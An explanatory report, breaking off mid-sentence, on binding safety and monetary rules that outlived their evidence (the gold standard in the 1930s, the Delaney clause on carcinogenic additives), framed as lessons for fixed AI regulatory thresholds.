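# Binding safety rules that outlived their evidence, and what they imply for fixed AI thresholds

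## What it means for a binding rule to outlive its evidence

In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) banned the dye Red No. 3 from food and ingested medicines because a 1960 law required it to. FDA (2025) wrote in its notice of the ban that the available science did not support claims that the dye put people at risk.

The agency was carrying out a precommitment, which is a decision made in advance to follow a fixed rule later, even if one would then prefer not to. The alternative, discretion, leaves the decision to whoever is in charge when the case arises. Governments have made precommitments about the value of money, pesticide residues in food, who may give blood and how much radiation a worker may receive. Laws and company policies on artificial intelligence (AI) now do something similar when they attach duties to a fixed amount of computation or a set level of dangerous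 ability in a model. In all these fields, people wrote the rule with the knowledge they had at the time, and that knowledge changes. Making a rule hard to change protects it from lobbying and panic, but also makes it harder to revise when new evidence appears.

Many precommitments take the form of a bright-line rule, which depends on one plain fact or number, with no weighing of circumstances. That fact is usually a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for the risk the rule's makers care about. One example is the American retirement rule for airline pilots, as it stood in 1983 when the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, examined it. The rule barred anyone aged 60 or over from piloting a commercial flight, using age as a proxy for fitness to fly. The Federal Aviation Administration admitted that the rule would ground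 pilots who might still be fit, but argued that the capacity to fly tends to decline with age and that no test could measure it well enough in individual pilots. The agency refused every exemption. This spared it the hearings and appeals that individual judgments would have brought, though it still paid to fight legal challenges and requests for waivers.

A proxy has to be easy to check and follow the real risk closely, but these two demands often conflict. The economist Nancy Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, calls them observability and tightness. Her example is a central bank that wants low inflation and can either peg its exchange rate or set the growth of the money supply. Anyone can check a peg. Money growth may track inflation more closely, but in her model the public cannot directly see what the bank has done with it. Stokey reports Atkeson and Kehoe's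 result that a bank that can bind itself should choose the tighter instrument, while a bank that cannot may do better with the visible one even if it is somewhat looser. The makers of safety rules face much the same choice, because a number that outsiders can verify makes cheating hard but may be a fairly poor measure of danger.

### Why anyone binds themselves

In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed why binding a government to a rule can be beneficial even when that government is competent, well informed and wholly devoted to its citizens' welfare. Binding can look like a pure loss, because an official with discretion can always do what the rule would have required, and can do something else when that would be better.

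Their simplest example is a flood plain. Suppose society is better off if nobody builds there, because the dams and levees needed to protect houses cost too much, but once houses are standing, protecting them is better than letting them flood. A government that judges each situation on its merits will then protect any houses that exist. People can predict this, so they build the houses, and the government builds the levees. Each decision was the best one available at the time, yet the outcome is worse than if the government had been unable to help. If the government had bound itself to refuse protection, it would never have had to refuse anyone, because nobody would have built there.

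The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2004), in *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics*, set out the general form in two periods when it awarded the pair the Nobel prize in economics. In period 1, people make choices that depend on what they expect the government to do in period 2. When period 2 arrives, those choices lie in the past and the government can no longer influence them, so it ignores them in picking its policy. Write *S* for social welfare, *x*₁ and *x*₂ for people's choices in the two periods, and *π*₂ for the later policy. A government that decides in period 2 chooses the policy at which

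∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) = 0.

A government that could fix the policy at the start would add one more term to the left-hand side:

(∂x₁/∂π₂) [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)].

The added term is the effect of the expected policy on people's earlier choices, multiplied by the effect of those choices on welfare. The two governments choose the same policy only if this term is zero. Otherwise the best plan is "time-inconsistent", meaning that the government that made it will later want to abandon it. People know this, so they won't believe an announcement alone.

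The paper became famous for its application to inflation. In the model, unemployment falls below its natural rate only while inflation is higher than people expected. A government with discretion is therefore always tempted to create a little more inflation than the public expects. The public comes to expect the extra inflation, so the country ends up with high inflation and no reduction in unemployment.

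A good rule need not be a single number fixed for ever. Kydland and Prescott, who made the founding argument for precommitment, noted in a footnote that their framework can handle uncertainty if policies are treated as functions of what people later observe. A rule that prescribes different actions for different findings is still a commitment. They wanted rules simple enough for the public to notice a breach, and hard to change "in all but emergency situations". As one possible device, they suggested that Congress legislate monetary and fiscal rules that took effect only after two years. Such a delay prevents a government from surprising the public, but still lets a legislature act, if slowly, on what it has learned.

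Stokey names two conditions for time inconsistency to be a problem: expectations about future policy must shape what people do now, and those private choices must affect others. A limit on a chemical in food meets these conditions only loosely. A manufacturer might invest in a doubtful additive in the hope of lenient treatment later, but this is hardly the main worry. Another of Stokey's reasons for having rules fits this case better, which is that they protect against bad officials. She models a government that switches at random between a far-sighted type and a short-sighted one. If the short-sighted type is likely enough to hold office, a simple rule is worth having, because a well-designed rule restrains that type a great deal and the far-sighted type only slightly. She thinks that many of the biggest policy blunders come from incompetence or special-interest pressure more than from time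 inconsistency itself.

That second justification makes revision awkward, because any procedure that lets a careful official bring in new evidence is also open to a careless one, or to one who owes the industry a favour. Stokey mentions reputation as a substitute for binding. Where the same situation recurs and the parties are patient, fear of losing a good reputation can discipline an official who has full discretion. This works less well when outsiders cannot easily see what the official did.

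### When a rule is cheaper than a standard

Lawmakers choose some fixed rules because they take little effort to apply, and temptation has little to do with the choice. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguished rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before people act, while a court or agency supplies the content of a standard afterwards. Kaplow (1997), a later survey titled *General Characteristics of Rules*, used pollution as an example. A rule lists the substances that nobody may release into the water supply, whereas a standard forbids the release of "hazardous" substances and lets a court decide, after a release, whether the substance was hazardous.

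The rule costs more to write than the standard because somebody must first study the substances, but lawmakers bear that cost only once. Under the standard, each firm has to guess what a court will decide and each court has to conduct its own inquiry, so those costs recur with every case. Rules therefore work best where the conduct is common. Kaplow's examples are dry-cleaning and automotive fluids, which many small businesses handle and few could assess for themselves. A standard may be better for a chemical that hardly anyone uses, because the case may never come up. Rules also tend to produce more compliance, because people can find out what the law is before they act.

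Two of his other points matter for rules that age. He separates when a law's content is decided from how precise it is. Tax codes are rules and are enormously detailed, so a bright-line rule is only the simplest kind of rule. He also denies that rules are inherently slow to change. Legislatures and agencies often revise tax and environmental law, and he sees no sign that the negligence standard adapts any faster. The prospect of revision makes a rule less valuable because people can rely on it less, but its guidance in the meantime still has some value.

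If Kaplow is right, a rule's rigidity comes from its design, above all from how hard its makers made it to amend. A brittle rule does great harm when facts change because it has no workable way to adjust. It can remain brittle for decades without doing any harm, as long as the facts stay the same. Lawyers have looked for remedies short of abandoning rules. Sunstein (1995), in *Problems with Rules*, argued for recognising a legitimate kind of revision in which officials and citizens may soften rigid rules.

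The consequences of amending a rule depend on why the rule exists. If it exists to reduce the number of inquiries, amending it requires new studies and some relearning. If it exists to make a promise believable, amending it may also make the promise less believable, and amending it under pressure may make the promise much less believable.

### A test for outlived rules

An outlived rule is one that had support when adopted, lost that support as evidence changed, and stayed binding at a real cost. A case has to meet four conditions:

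1. The rule had support when its makers adopted it.
2. Later evidence removed that support.
3. The rule stayed binding all the same.
4. Someone can show what it cost to keep it.

A rule had support at adoption if the knowledge of the day supported it. A rule that had no evidence for it, or that good evidence already contradicted, was wrong from the start. Such a rule can do as much harm as an outlived one, but its makers needed to do better work before adopting it, whereas the makers of an outlived rule needed a way to revise it.

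Evidence can remove a rule's support by showing that the danger is smaller than people feared or by supplying something better than the proxy the rule uses. The age limit for pilots rested partly on the absence of a good individual test, so such a test would have undercut the limit even if pilots went on ageing exactly as before. By 1983 the aviation agency had repeatedly promoted research into one, and the most recent study had found no better alternative. The agency knew that the rule excluded some pilots unnecessarily, but the rule had not outlived its evidence. Over-inclusion that a rule's makers foresaw and accepted is an expected drawback of a bright line. Where scientists still disagree about whether the danger is smaller, the case should count as disputed.

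The condition about evidence also separates outlived rules from unpopular ones, and confusing the two is the easiest mistake to make. A precommitment is meant to be kept even when keeping it is painful. Suppose a government has sworn to build no levees and a few families have moved to the flood plain anyway. Refusing to protect them will look cruel, the harm will be obvious, and almost everyone may want to break the promise. Yet nobody has learned anything that the rule's makers did not know. They expected this temptation and wrote the rule to defeat it. The useful test is whether those makers would adopt the rule again given today's knowledge, not whether the people now in charge want to be rid of it, because people quite often want to be rid of good rules.

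A rule that officials have quietly stopped enforcing does not count as binding here. Nor does a rule's absurdity count as a cost by itself. A ban on a harmless substance may cost manufacturers almost nothing if they have a cheap substitute. Any estimate of a rule's cost should also subtract the benefits it still provides, because a rule whose scientific basis has gone can still save on hearings and protect officials from lobbying.

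### When misfit overtakes the benefit

This example and its numbers were invented for this report. Suppose a binding rule gains 10 units a year over discretion, before subtracting any loss from misfit. The rule fits the facts perfectly when adopted, but the fit then worsens, and the loss from misfit is 0.4*t*² units a year after *t* years. After two years the loss is 1.6 units a year, which hardly anyone would notice. After five years it reaches 10 and cancels the gain, and from then on the rule loses more each year than it gains.

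Now suppose that revision costs 30 units, paid once, for studies, hearings and the losses of firms that invested under the old rule. The net loss that builds up between year 5 and year *T* is

(0.4/3)(T³ − 125) − 10(T − 5),

and it equals 30 when *T* is about 8.5. Someone who paid to repeal the rule in year 5 would thus have recovered the expense in roughly three and a half years. By year 8.5 misfit costs almost 29 units a year, and the rule has lost nearly all of the 33 units that it had earned by year 5. The losses already suffered are no reason to act at that point, since nobody can recover them. The reason to act is the size of the losses still to come.

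The arithmetic leaves out most of what makes real cases hard. Nobody sees the curve, because evidence arrives unevenly and later studies overturn some of it. People may not agree on when year 5 was until long after it has passed. The misfit may fall on patients or consumers while the saving goes to officials, and a single net figure hides that dispute. The arithmetic also doesn't discount future losses. Finally, the saving of 10 units can depend on the decision to revise. If it comes from people's belief that the rule will hold, a revision they expect in year 5 begins to shrink it in year 1.

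## The gold standard in the Great Depression

A country on the gold standard fixed the price of gold in its own currency, and its central bank promised to exchange notes for gold at that price on demand. The United States set the price at $20.67 an ounce. Economists call the official price a currency's parity and the promise convertibility. Because countries on the standard all tied their currencies to gold, exchange rates between them barely moved.

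In the early 1930s this promise obliged many central banks to tighten credit during a deep slump. The rule was monetary policy rather than risk regulation, because it protected the value of money. It is still an unusually good case for measuring the harm a precommitment can do, because dozens of countries made the same promise and broke it at different times.

### From lost gold to lost jobs

When a country imported more than it exported, or investors started to doubt its currency, people exchanged notes for gold and shipped the gold abroad, which reduced the central bank's reserves. Most central banks had to hold gold equal to a fixed share of their liabilities, usually close to the US Federal Reserve's 40 percent. If a bank was already at a 40 percent minimum and lost one million in gold, it had to shrink its liabilities by 2.5 million. It could do this by raising its discount rate, the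 rate at which it lent to commercial banks. A higher rate attracted foreign money and made borrowing more expensive at home, so firms and households spent less and prices fell. In theory, the country's goods eventually became cheap enough abroad to bring the gold back.

Falling prices did a lot of damage. Bernanke and James (1990), in *The Gold Standard, Deflation, and Financial Crisis in the Great Depression*, considered three ways deflation could lead to unemployment. If wages fall more slowly than prices, each worker costs an employer more in real terms. If people expect prices to fall by 10 percent in a year, cash gains about 10 percent in buying power, so lenders will not accept a real return below that. Debts stay fixed in money terms while incomes shrink, which ruins borrowers and then their banks.

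Bernanke and James (1991) found mixed evidence that rising real wages caused the unemployment, since Germany had perhaps the worst unemployment of any major country and almost no rise in real wages. They put more weight on banking crises. In 1930, before the worst of these crises, industrial production fell by 8 percent in the 11 countries that went on to have serious banking trouble and by 6 percent in the 13 that did not. In 1932 it fell by 16 percent in the first group and 2 percent in the second. The gold standard made a banking crisis harder to stop, because a central bank that lent freely to failing banks risked losing more gold, so it typically tightened credit instead.

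The gold standard also forced a central bank that lost gold to contract the money supply or break its promise to exchange money for gold, but it did not force one that gained gold to expand. The United States held over 40 percent of the monetary gold in the 24 countries that Bernanke and James studied, and France raised its share from about 15 percent in 1928 to 32 percent in 1932. Much of the rest was legally required as backing for money already issued. According to League of Nations figures that they cite, 41 countries held $9,378 million in gold in 1929, of which only $2,178 million exceeded the legal requirements.

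### Why governments trusted it

The gold standard earned its reputation before 1914, when it ran for more than thirty years without a major convertibility crisis. *The Slide to Protectionism in the Great Depression* (Eichengreen and Irwin, 2009) reports an estimate that stable exchange rates accounted for perhaps 20 percent of the growth in world trade between 1880 and 1910. The Bank of England, at the centre of the system, had little reason to hoard gold because it was run for profit and the gold in its vaults yielded no income.

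The pre-war promise also had an exception. Governments suspended convertibility in wartime and went back to the old parity as soon as they could afterwards. Bordo and Kydland, whose work Bernanke and James discuss, count this as part of the rule's normal operation. A government known for returning to its old parity could borrow more cheaply during a war, because lenders expected repayment in money of about the same value. (This is the same Kydland who helped to found the theory of time inconsistency.)

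After the First World War, central Europe went through hyperinflation and other countries through milder inflations, and most governments wanted to return to the gold standard. Britain did so in May 1925 at its pre-war parity, despite John Maynard Keynes's warning that this would overvalue the pound. Belgium followed in 1926, and France returned in steps between 1926 and 1928 at a new, lower parity. By the end of 1928, only a handful of countries were still off gold. Several governments also forbade their central banks to hold or trade government securities in any quantity, to prevent finance ministries from funding their spending with newly printed money. The Bank of France was under such a ban, which is one reason its large gold inflows did so little to raise French prices.

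Eichengreen and Irwin list what had changed since 1914. Prices were higher but many parities were the same, so the world's gold covered a smaller share of transactions. Central banks made up the shortage by holding pounds and dollars, which were only as safe as the British and American promises to convert them into gold. Wider voting rights, stronger unions and more concern about unemployment made people doubt that a central bank would put defending its parity first. Gustav Cassel, a Swedish economist, warned from 1920 that a mismanaged gold standard could bring on a severe depression, according to Econbrowser's *Who anticipated the Great Depression?* Restoring gold was defensible on the record of the previous half-century, but the conditions behind that record had already changed.

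### The exits

In 1928 the Federal Reserve tightened credit, mainly to slow stock-market speculation, while France was drawing in gold. Other countries lost gold and had to tighten too. Wholesale prices in the countries on gold fell by about 13 percent in 1930 and again in 1931. Orthodox opinion ruled out budget deficits, so in Eichengreen and Irwin's account a government could let wages and prices fall, restrict imports and foreign payments, or leave the gold standard.

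In May 1931 Austria's largest bank, the Creditanstalt, failed. The panic spread to Germany, which in July imposed foreign exchange controls that froze British merchant banks' loans there. The Bank of England began to lose gold quickly. With unemployment already rising, it was reluctant to raise interest rates further, and in September 1931 Britain left the gold standard. Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden let their currencies fall within days, and Japan followed in December. The United States suspended gold payments in March 1933 and devalued the dollar from April. Belgium devalued in March 1935, and France held out until October 1936.

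### Leavers and stayers compared

The classic study of these exits is by Eichengreen and Sachs (1984), in *Exchange Rates and Economic Recovery in the 1930s*, which the *Journal of Economic History* published the next year. They took ten countries of western Europe and compared the gold value of each currency in 1935 with its industrial production in that year, setting both at 100 for 1929. The line that best fits the ten points is

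production in 1935 = 153.9 − 0.69 × (gold value of the currency in 1935).

France had not devalued, so its currency stood at 100, and the line predicts production of about 85. The pound had fallen to 59, and the line predicts British production of about 113. Differences in exchange rates account for 56 percent of the variation in production among the ten countries. Countries that devalued further also tended to have lower real wages, larger exports and bigger cuts in their discount rates, as one would expect if devaluation was raising production.

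The sample is small, with only ten points. Belgium lies well off the line, presumably because it devalued so late, and so does Germany, which kept its parity behind exchange controls. Eichengreen and Sachs excluded the United States on the grounds that the Depression largely began there. They stopped at 1935 because a year later no countries were left on gold for comparison, and because rearmament was beginning to drive recovery.

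Bernanke and James extended the comparison to 24 countries. Between 1932 and 1935, industrial production grew on average about seven percentage points a year faster in countries off gold than in countries on it, although the two groups grew at about the same pace in 1933.

Chaining their annual growth rates gives the following approximate levels of industrial production, with 1929 set at 100. The three countries still on gold in 1936 are France, the Netherlands and Poland.

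| Year | Britain (left 1931) | France (left 1936) | 14 countries that left in 1931 | 3 countries still on gold in 1936 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1929 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1930 | 92 | 99 | 95 | 96 |
| 1931 | 84 | 86 | 84 | 86 |
| 1932 | 84 | 71 | 79 | 73 |
| 1933 | 88 | 80 | 85 | 80 |
| 1934 | 98 | 75 | 97 | 82 |
| 1935 | 105 | 72 | 107 | 82 |

By 1931 production had fallen almost as far below its 1929 level in France as in Britain. Four years later it was about a quarter above its 1931 level in Britain and about a sixth below in France. Over the same four years, wholesale prices rose by about 5 percent in Britain and fell by about a third in France. Using 1929 as the base probably makes Britain's recovery look somewhat stronger, if Keynes was right that an overvalued pound had held Britain back in the late 1920s, but it does not affect the comparison from 1931 onwards.

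Governments chose when to leave the gold standard, so those that left may have differed in other ways that helped their economies recover. Eichengreen and Sachs gave three replies to this objection. Devaluation came before recovery in every case, on annual data. The fast-growing countries were gaining gold, so growth cannot have forced them off the gold standard. And a country's commitment to its gold parity depended largely on its experience in the early 1920s, well before the Depression.

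The third reply is the most important, but it has a gap, because a violent inflation in the 1920s could also have left a country with weak banks. Austria, Germany, Hungary and Poland all had hyperinflation and then banking panics in 1931. However, Bernanke and James count Austria, Germany and Hungary as having left in 1931 because they imposed exchange controls that year, so weak banks should have lowered the leavers' average. This broad definition of leaving has a drawback, since Germany and Canada kept trying to hold their old exchange rates after they had "left".

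It is also unclear how leaving gold helped. In 1932 prices fell by about 13 percent in countries on gold and by about 1 percent in countries off it, yet money supplies grew at much the same rate in both groups. Bernanke and James suggested that people in the countries that left began to expect higher prices and so held less cash, which pushed prices up.

Ellison, Lee and O'Rourke (2024), in *The Ends of 27 Big Depressions*, tested the role of expectations with a much larger dataset of over 230,000 monthly and quarterly observations of more than 1,500 variables. Nobody surveyed inflation expectations in the 1930s, so they estimated them with statistical methods that forecasters now use to track an economy in real time. In countries that left gold on a clear date, expected inflation rose soon afterwards. Higher expected inflation lowers the real interest rate, which makes it cheaper to borrow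 and spend.

*The Ends of 27 Big Depressions* (2024) tests in three ways whether leaving the gold standard caused the rise in expected inflation. One test compares each country that left with a weighted average of other countries, built to resemble it. All three point to a causal effect, but they cover fewer than 27 countries because many exits were too gradual to date. An earlier version with a larger sample, *The Ends of 30 Big Depressions* (2020), claimed a causal effect for five countries.

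### Gains at the neighbours' expense

The gap between Britain and France could widen because Britain did better or because France did worse. Eichengreen and Sachs found that devaluing countries gained gold. This drew gold away from countries still on the standard, which then had to tighten monetary policy further. They concluded that each devaluation, taken alone, hurt other countries.

Eichengreen and Sachs's model shows that this was avoidable. A devaluation raises the value, in local money, of the gold a country's central bank already owns. If the bank keeps money so tight that it loses no gold, output abroad must fall. If it issues enough new money for some gold to flow out, output abroad may rise. When all countries devalue together and let their money supplies grow in step, output rises everywhere, but a joint devaluation with no new money has no immediate effect on output. Governments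 in the 1930s devalued without coordination and mostly kept money tight, so Eichengreen and Sachs criticise them for devaluing too sporadically and too rarely.

The countries that stayed on gold then protected themselves in ways that hurt other countries. France put a 15 percent surcharge on British goods and tightened its import quotas. Eichengreen and Irwin found that countries on gold generally raised trade barriers more than countries that had left, because staying on gold meant giving up the other ways of fighting the slump.

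Part of the 33-point gap between Britain and France in 1935 was a transfer from France to Britain, so the gold standard harmed the world as a whole less than that gap suggests. This made little difference to the French government in 1932, because its neighbours had already left the gold standard and their departure added to the harm France suffered by staying.

### How far gold tied the Federal Reserve

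The United States is a less clear example of the gold standard doing harm by constraining officials. The economist Peter Temin has argued that even the Federal Reserve, with all its gold, could not have expanded the money supply without setting off an outflow. If he is wrong, officials in the world's largest economy had discretion and used it badly, and the damage there is weak evidence against the rule.

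In *Was the Federal Reserve Constrained by the Gold Standard* (2006), Hsieh and Romer looked for evidence of such a constraint in an episode from 1932, when the Federal Reserve bought $1 billion of securities to push money into the economy. If investors had feared a devaluation, they would have paid less for dollars to be delivered months later and wanted higher interest on American assets. Hsieh and Romer found virtually no sign of either. The financial press and the Federal Reserve's own records also showed little worry about an attack on the dollar. An earlier version of the study, *Was the Federal Reserve Fettered?* (2001), traced the decision to stop buying in the summer of 1932 to a flawed understanding of monetary policy and to quarrels among the twelve regional reserve banks.

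Bordo, Choudhri and Schwartz, in *Was Expansionary Monetary Policy Feasible During the Great Contraction?*, came to a similar view by simulating large purchases in two periods, October 1930 to February 1931 and September 1931 to January 1932. They found that these purchases would have averted the banking panics without exhausting American gold. In their view, the gold standard constrained monetary policy only in small, open economies with limited reserves.

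Neither study settles how investors would have reacted to a much larger programme, particularly in the autumn of 1931, when the pound had just fallen and the dollar was the obvious next target. But together they make it hard to blame the rule for most of what the Federal Reserve failed to do before 1933. Eichengreen (2014), in *Doctrinal Determinants, Domestic and International, of Federal Reserve Policy 1914-1933*, likewise treats international concerns as at most one influence on the Federal Reserve's decisions. This leaves the European evidence largely intact, because Eichengreen and Sachs's ten countries do not include the United States, and most of them were the kind of economy that Bordo, Choudhri and Schwartz agree was constrained.

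### Why governments held on

By 1933 Britain and the Scandinavian countries had left gold and were visibly recovering. Eichengreen and Temin (2000), in *The Gold Standard and the Great Depression*, attribute other countries' persistence with gold to a mentality that political leaders and central bankers shared and reinforced in their dealings with one another. They saw the gold parity as a contract to be honoured even if that meant mass unemployment, and deflation as the unavoidable correction of an earlier boom. A banker who believed this had no reason to count falling prices as evidence against the gold standard, because he expected a working gold standard to produce them. Eichengreen and Temin argue that mass politics defeated this outlook, but only after countries had dragged one another into the Depression through their policies.

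Explanations based on mentality are hard to test, but *Do Old Habits Die Hard?* (Monnet and Puy, 2019) provides some support for them. It examines the monetary system of 1944 to 1971, when only the United States had to hold gold against its currency. Other central banks still backed their notes with gold. Those that had spent longer on the gold standard or had older policymakers followed the old ratios more closely.

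Recent inflation gave people a more concrete reason to stay on gold. France had fought off repeated collapses of the franc between 1922 and 1926, and until 1936 neither the public nor officials would consider devaluing. Many Germans expected that leaving gold would bring back hyperinflation. Germany also owed reparations fixed in dollars of constant gold content, so devaluing the mark would have increased the debt in marks. Eichengreen and Sachs find it ironic that the countries that had worked hardest to restore their pre-war parities in the 1920s gave them up most readily in the 1930s, while countries that had suffered inflation and settled for a new parity defended it to the end.

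Britain's experience did not bear out these fears. Its wholesale prices fell by about 4 percent in 1932 and then rose by between 1 and 4 percent a year up to 1935. Most of the other countries that left gold early also had stable prices by 1933 and only mild inflation afterwards. A German official might reasonably have thought his country's money was more fragile than Britain's, but the French case for waiting looked weaker each year.

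Governments were also afraid to leave the gold standard on their own. A central bank that eased credit when others did not lost gold at once, and investors watched for any sign that a government's commitment to gold was weakening. In July 1933 six countries still on gold signed a protocol in Paris to defend it together, and speculation against the Dutch and Swiss currencies died down. The Scandinavian countries left gold soon after Britain did, which suggests that leaving was much easier once another country had done so.

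Eichengreen and Irwin think the best response would have been an agreement among all the members to hold less gold against their money. Governments disagreed about what was wrong, so they did not reach one. By 1936 they had separately reached much the same result, with exchange rates largely back where they started, but they also had the tariffs and quotas they had imposed along the way.

### What carries over to safety rules

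A government on the gold standard could hardly hold an open inquiry into whether its parity still made sense, because a hint that the parity might change could drain the central bank's gold reserves within days. Regulators who limit a chemical in food don't run this risk, so they have less excuse than central bankers had for refusing to examine new evidence in public.

The countries that stayed on gold after about 1933 most clearly meet the four conditions for an outlived rule. The pre-war record had supported the rule, recoveries in countries off gold had undercut the case for it, the rule still bound them, and the harm is visible in their factories' output. Britain is a weaker example because it left when the harm became clear, and the United States is weaker still. The rule therefore outlived its evidence in some countries but not others, depending on how hard each government found it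 to leave.

The gold standard's design is relevant to safety rules because it allowed for war, which its makers knew well, but not for a worldwide slump. Governments could suspend convertibility during a war and return to it later. Lawmakers had also added reserve ratios and bans on trading government securities to prevent inflation, and these left central banks with even less room to respond when prices fell.

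## The Delaney clause and the ban on additives that cause cancer

In 1958 Congress forbade the FDA to approve any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals, however small the risk. The rule is named after James Delaney, the New York congressman who campaigned for it. Unlike the gold standard, it came with a plan for new evidence. When Congress extended the rule to colours in 1960, the administration promised to ask Congress for a change if scientists found a sound way to set safe doses.

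### What Congress enacted and what it knew

Under the 1958 clause, an additive can never "be deemed to be safe if it is found to induce cancer" in people or animals that eat it, or in other tests suited to judging food additives. The 1960 version provides that a colour found to cause cancer in "man or animal" "shall be deemed unsafe, and shall not be listed". Listing is the approval a colour needs before anyone may use it. FDA has to consider how much of the colour people will consume and what margin of safety experts would want when it assesses any other hazard, but for cancer it considers only whether the colour causes it.

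The clause was partly a response to Aramite, a pesticide that FDA had allowed in food in small quantities although it was a known carcinogen. Delaney told a House hearing that this decision had opened a door that "should be slammed shut and locked", according to *Les v. Reilly*, a later court ruling on the clause (Schroeder, 1992). FDA's own bill had no such clause, because the agency thought a general safety test would cover cancer anyway. In *Delaney Lives!*, the lawyer James Turner (1998), who defends the clause, writes that the House committee left it out and that the Eisenhower administration changed its mind in the two weeks before the floor debate. An assistant secretary told Congress that it was "anomalous" to single out one class of diseases, but that his department would accept a mention of cancer if it calmed people's fears.

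Scientists knew little about carcinogens at the time. The cosmetics industry later counted four known human carcinogens by 1958, and 37 human and more than 500 animal carcinogens by 1978. Arthur Flemming, the secretary of health, education and welfare, testified in 1960 that nobody could say how to set a safe dose of any carcinogen. Other witnesses disagreed, and a presidential advisory panel thought some doses were very unlikely to cause cancer in animals. The House committee heard these objections and sided with Flemming. The clause had support when Congress adopted it, but experts already disputed its central assumption.

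### Exceptions made by Congress

Congress made its first exception in 1962, allowing animal drugs such as diethylstilbestrol (DES) if they left no detectable residue in the meat. DES is a carcinogen but passes quickly out of a treated animal, according to a court opinion on Louisiana State University's Medical and Public Health Law Site.

In 1977 FDA proposed to ban the sweetener saccharin because it caused cancer in animals. Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label, but did not change the Delaney clause. Two years later, tests suggested that nitrite, a common meat preservative, might also cause cancer in animals. FDA and the Department of Agriculture asked the attorney general whether they could phase nitrite out if it did. According to Turner, the attorney general replied that the agencies had to decide whether nitrite was a carcinogen, and that Congress would then decide whether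 anyone could go on using it.

Going back to Congress worked for saccharin, which millions of people used, but a manufacturer of a minor dye or fungicide could hardly expect Congress to pass a law on its behalf. Turner adds that Jamie Whitten, a powerful Mississippi congressman and friend of Delaney's, discouraged any wider reform until he left the House in January 1995.

### Grapes and raisins

The clause caused the most trouble with pesticides, which Congress had regulated separately in 1954. For raw crops, regulators set a tolerance, the largest residue that may legally remain, and could weigh a pesticide's benefits against its risks. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took over this job from the FDA in 1970.

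Suppose a grower sprayed grapes with a fungicide that causes cancer in rats. EPA could allow a residue on fresh grapes if it thought the benefits justified the risk. Drying grapes removes water, so a gram of raisins may contain more fungicide than a gram of fresh grapes. If the concentration in the raisins rose above the tolerance for grapes, the residue legally became a food additive and the Delaney clause forbade it, even though the raisins from a bunch of grapes might contain no more fungicide in total than the bunch did. If the concentration stayed within the tolerance, the statute let the residue "flow through" into the processed food, even when it was a carcinogen.

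EPA applied the law more strictly than this. Bauer (1997), in *The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996*, reports that the agency required a separate approval whenever processing raised the concentration of a pesticide residue, even if it stayed below the tolerance for the raw crop. If the clause barred that approval, EPA also refused to allow the pesticide on the raw crop, arguing that farmers could not know how their harvest would be sold. A fungicide could therefore be legal on a crop that nobody processed but illegal on one that was processed, such as grapes, regardless of the risk from each.

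### How much risk each standard would remove

In 1985 EPA asked the National Research Council to examine the problem. The council's *Regulating Pesticides in Food* (1987) estimated the cancer risk from residues of 28 pesticides that EPA knew or suspected to cause tumours. It then compared four possible standards. Under two of them, EPA would withdraw approval only when the estimated lifetime risk from a pesticide on a crop exceeded one in a million.

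| Standard | Residues that count towards a ban | Estimated risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| Zero risk | Raw and processed foods | 100% |
| Zero risk | Processed foods only | 55% |
| One in a million | Raw and processed foods | 98% |
| One in a million | Processed foods only | 35% |

In the two standards limited to processed foods, a ban also covers the raw crop from which the food comes.

The committee emphasised the contrast between a 98 percent and a 55 percent reduction in estimated risk, because the standard that achieved 55 percent resembled the Delaney clause as usually read. Most of that contrast comes from which foods each standard covers. About 45 percent of the estimated risk came from foods the clause did not cover because they had no processed form in EPA's classification, including meat, milk and many fruits and vegetables. When both standards cover the same foods, zero risk always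 removes more risk than a one-in-a-million standard. The better argument for the one-in-a-million standard is that it revokes fewer tolerances. Applied to all foods, it would revoke 32 percent of the tolerances for these pesticides, whereas zero risk would revoke all of them to remove the last 2 percent of the risk.

The estimates are rough because the committee assumed that every residue was at its legal limit and used EPA's figures for each pesticide's potency, which no outside scientists had formally reviewed. It also did not account for the benefits of individual pesticides. It told readers to rely on the general pattern more than on any single number.

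The study's more damaging finding was that EPA had used the clause to refuse new pesticides that were weak carcinogens, but had never used it to revoke an existing tolerance, usually because the agency lacked acceptable data. About 90 percent of the estimated risk came from tolerances granted before 1978. The clause therefore protected older, more dangerous products from safer competitors. Enforcing it against the old products one at a time could also backfire, because farmers might replace a banned fungicide with a worse one that EPA had not yet banned.

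### The courts refuse an exception

FDA and EPA both tried to solve the problem themselves by reading into the clause a de minimis exception, an exemption for risks too small to matter. FDA did so first, in 1986, when it listed two dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, for use in external cosmetics, although both caused cancer in laboratory animals. A panel of government scientists had estimated the lifetime risk to users at no more than one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in nine million for the red. FDA said that any risk below one in a million would generally qualify for the exception. Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued.

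Williams (1987), writing for the appeals court in *Public Citizen v. Young*, agreed that the risks were trivial. He cited an industry calculation that eating one peanut every 250 days, with the permitted level of aflatoxin, a natural carcinogen, carries a one-in-a-million lifetime risk. The riskier dye posed one ninth of that risk. He also saw that the clause might reduce safety, since a manufacturer barred from using a very weak carcinogen could switch to a dye that was more harmful in some other way.

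Williams nevertheless ruled against FDA, "with some reluctance". The wording left no room for an exception, and the House committee had rejected nearly the same proposal in 1960. Several members of Congress had thought of colours as mere decoration, so they may have expected an overly strict rule to do little harm. Congress had also arranged for officials to revisit its scientific assumption in case it was wrong. "That moment may well have arrived, but we cannot provide the desired escape," Williams wrote. The cosmetics industry asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. Although the government had lost, it opposed the request in a Justice Department brief, *Cosmetic, Toiletry and Fragrance Association v. Public Citizen*, and the Court declined to hear the case.

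By then, Williams noted, theory and data supported a harmless dose for substances that promote the growth of tumours, but still pointed to no safe dose for substances that start them. Flemming's assumption therefore held for only some carcinogens. The bigger change was that scientists could now estimate an upper limit on a risk even where no dose was perfectly safe, so officials could conclude that a risk was negligible without a proven safe dose.

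EPA announced a similar exception for pesticides in October 1988. It applied the exception to several products, including the four at issue in the court case that followed:

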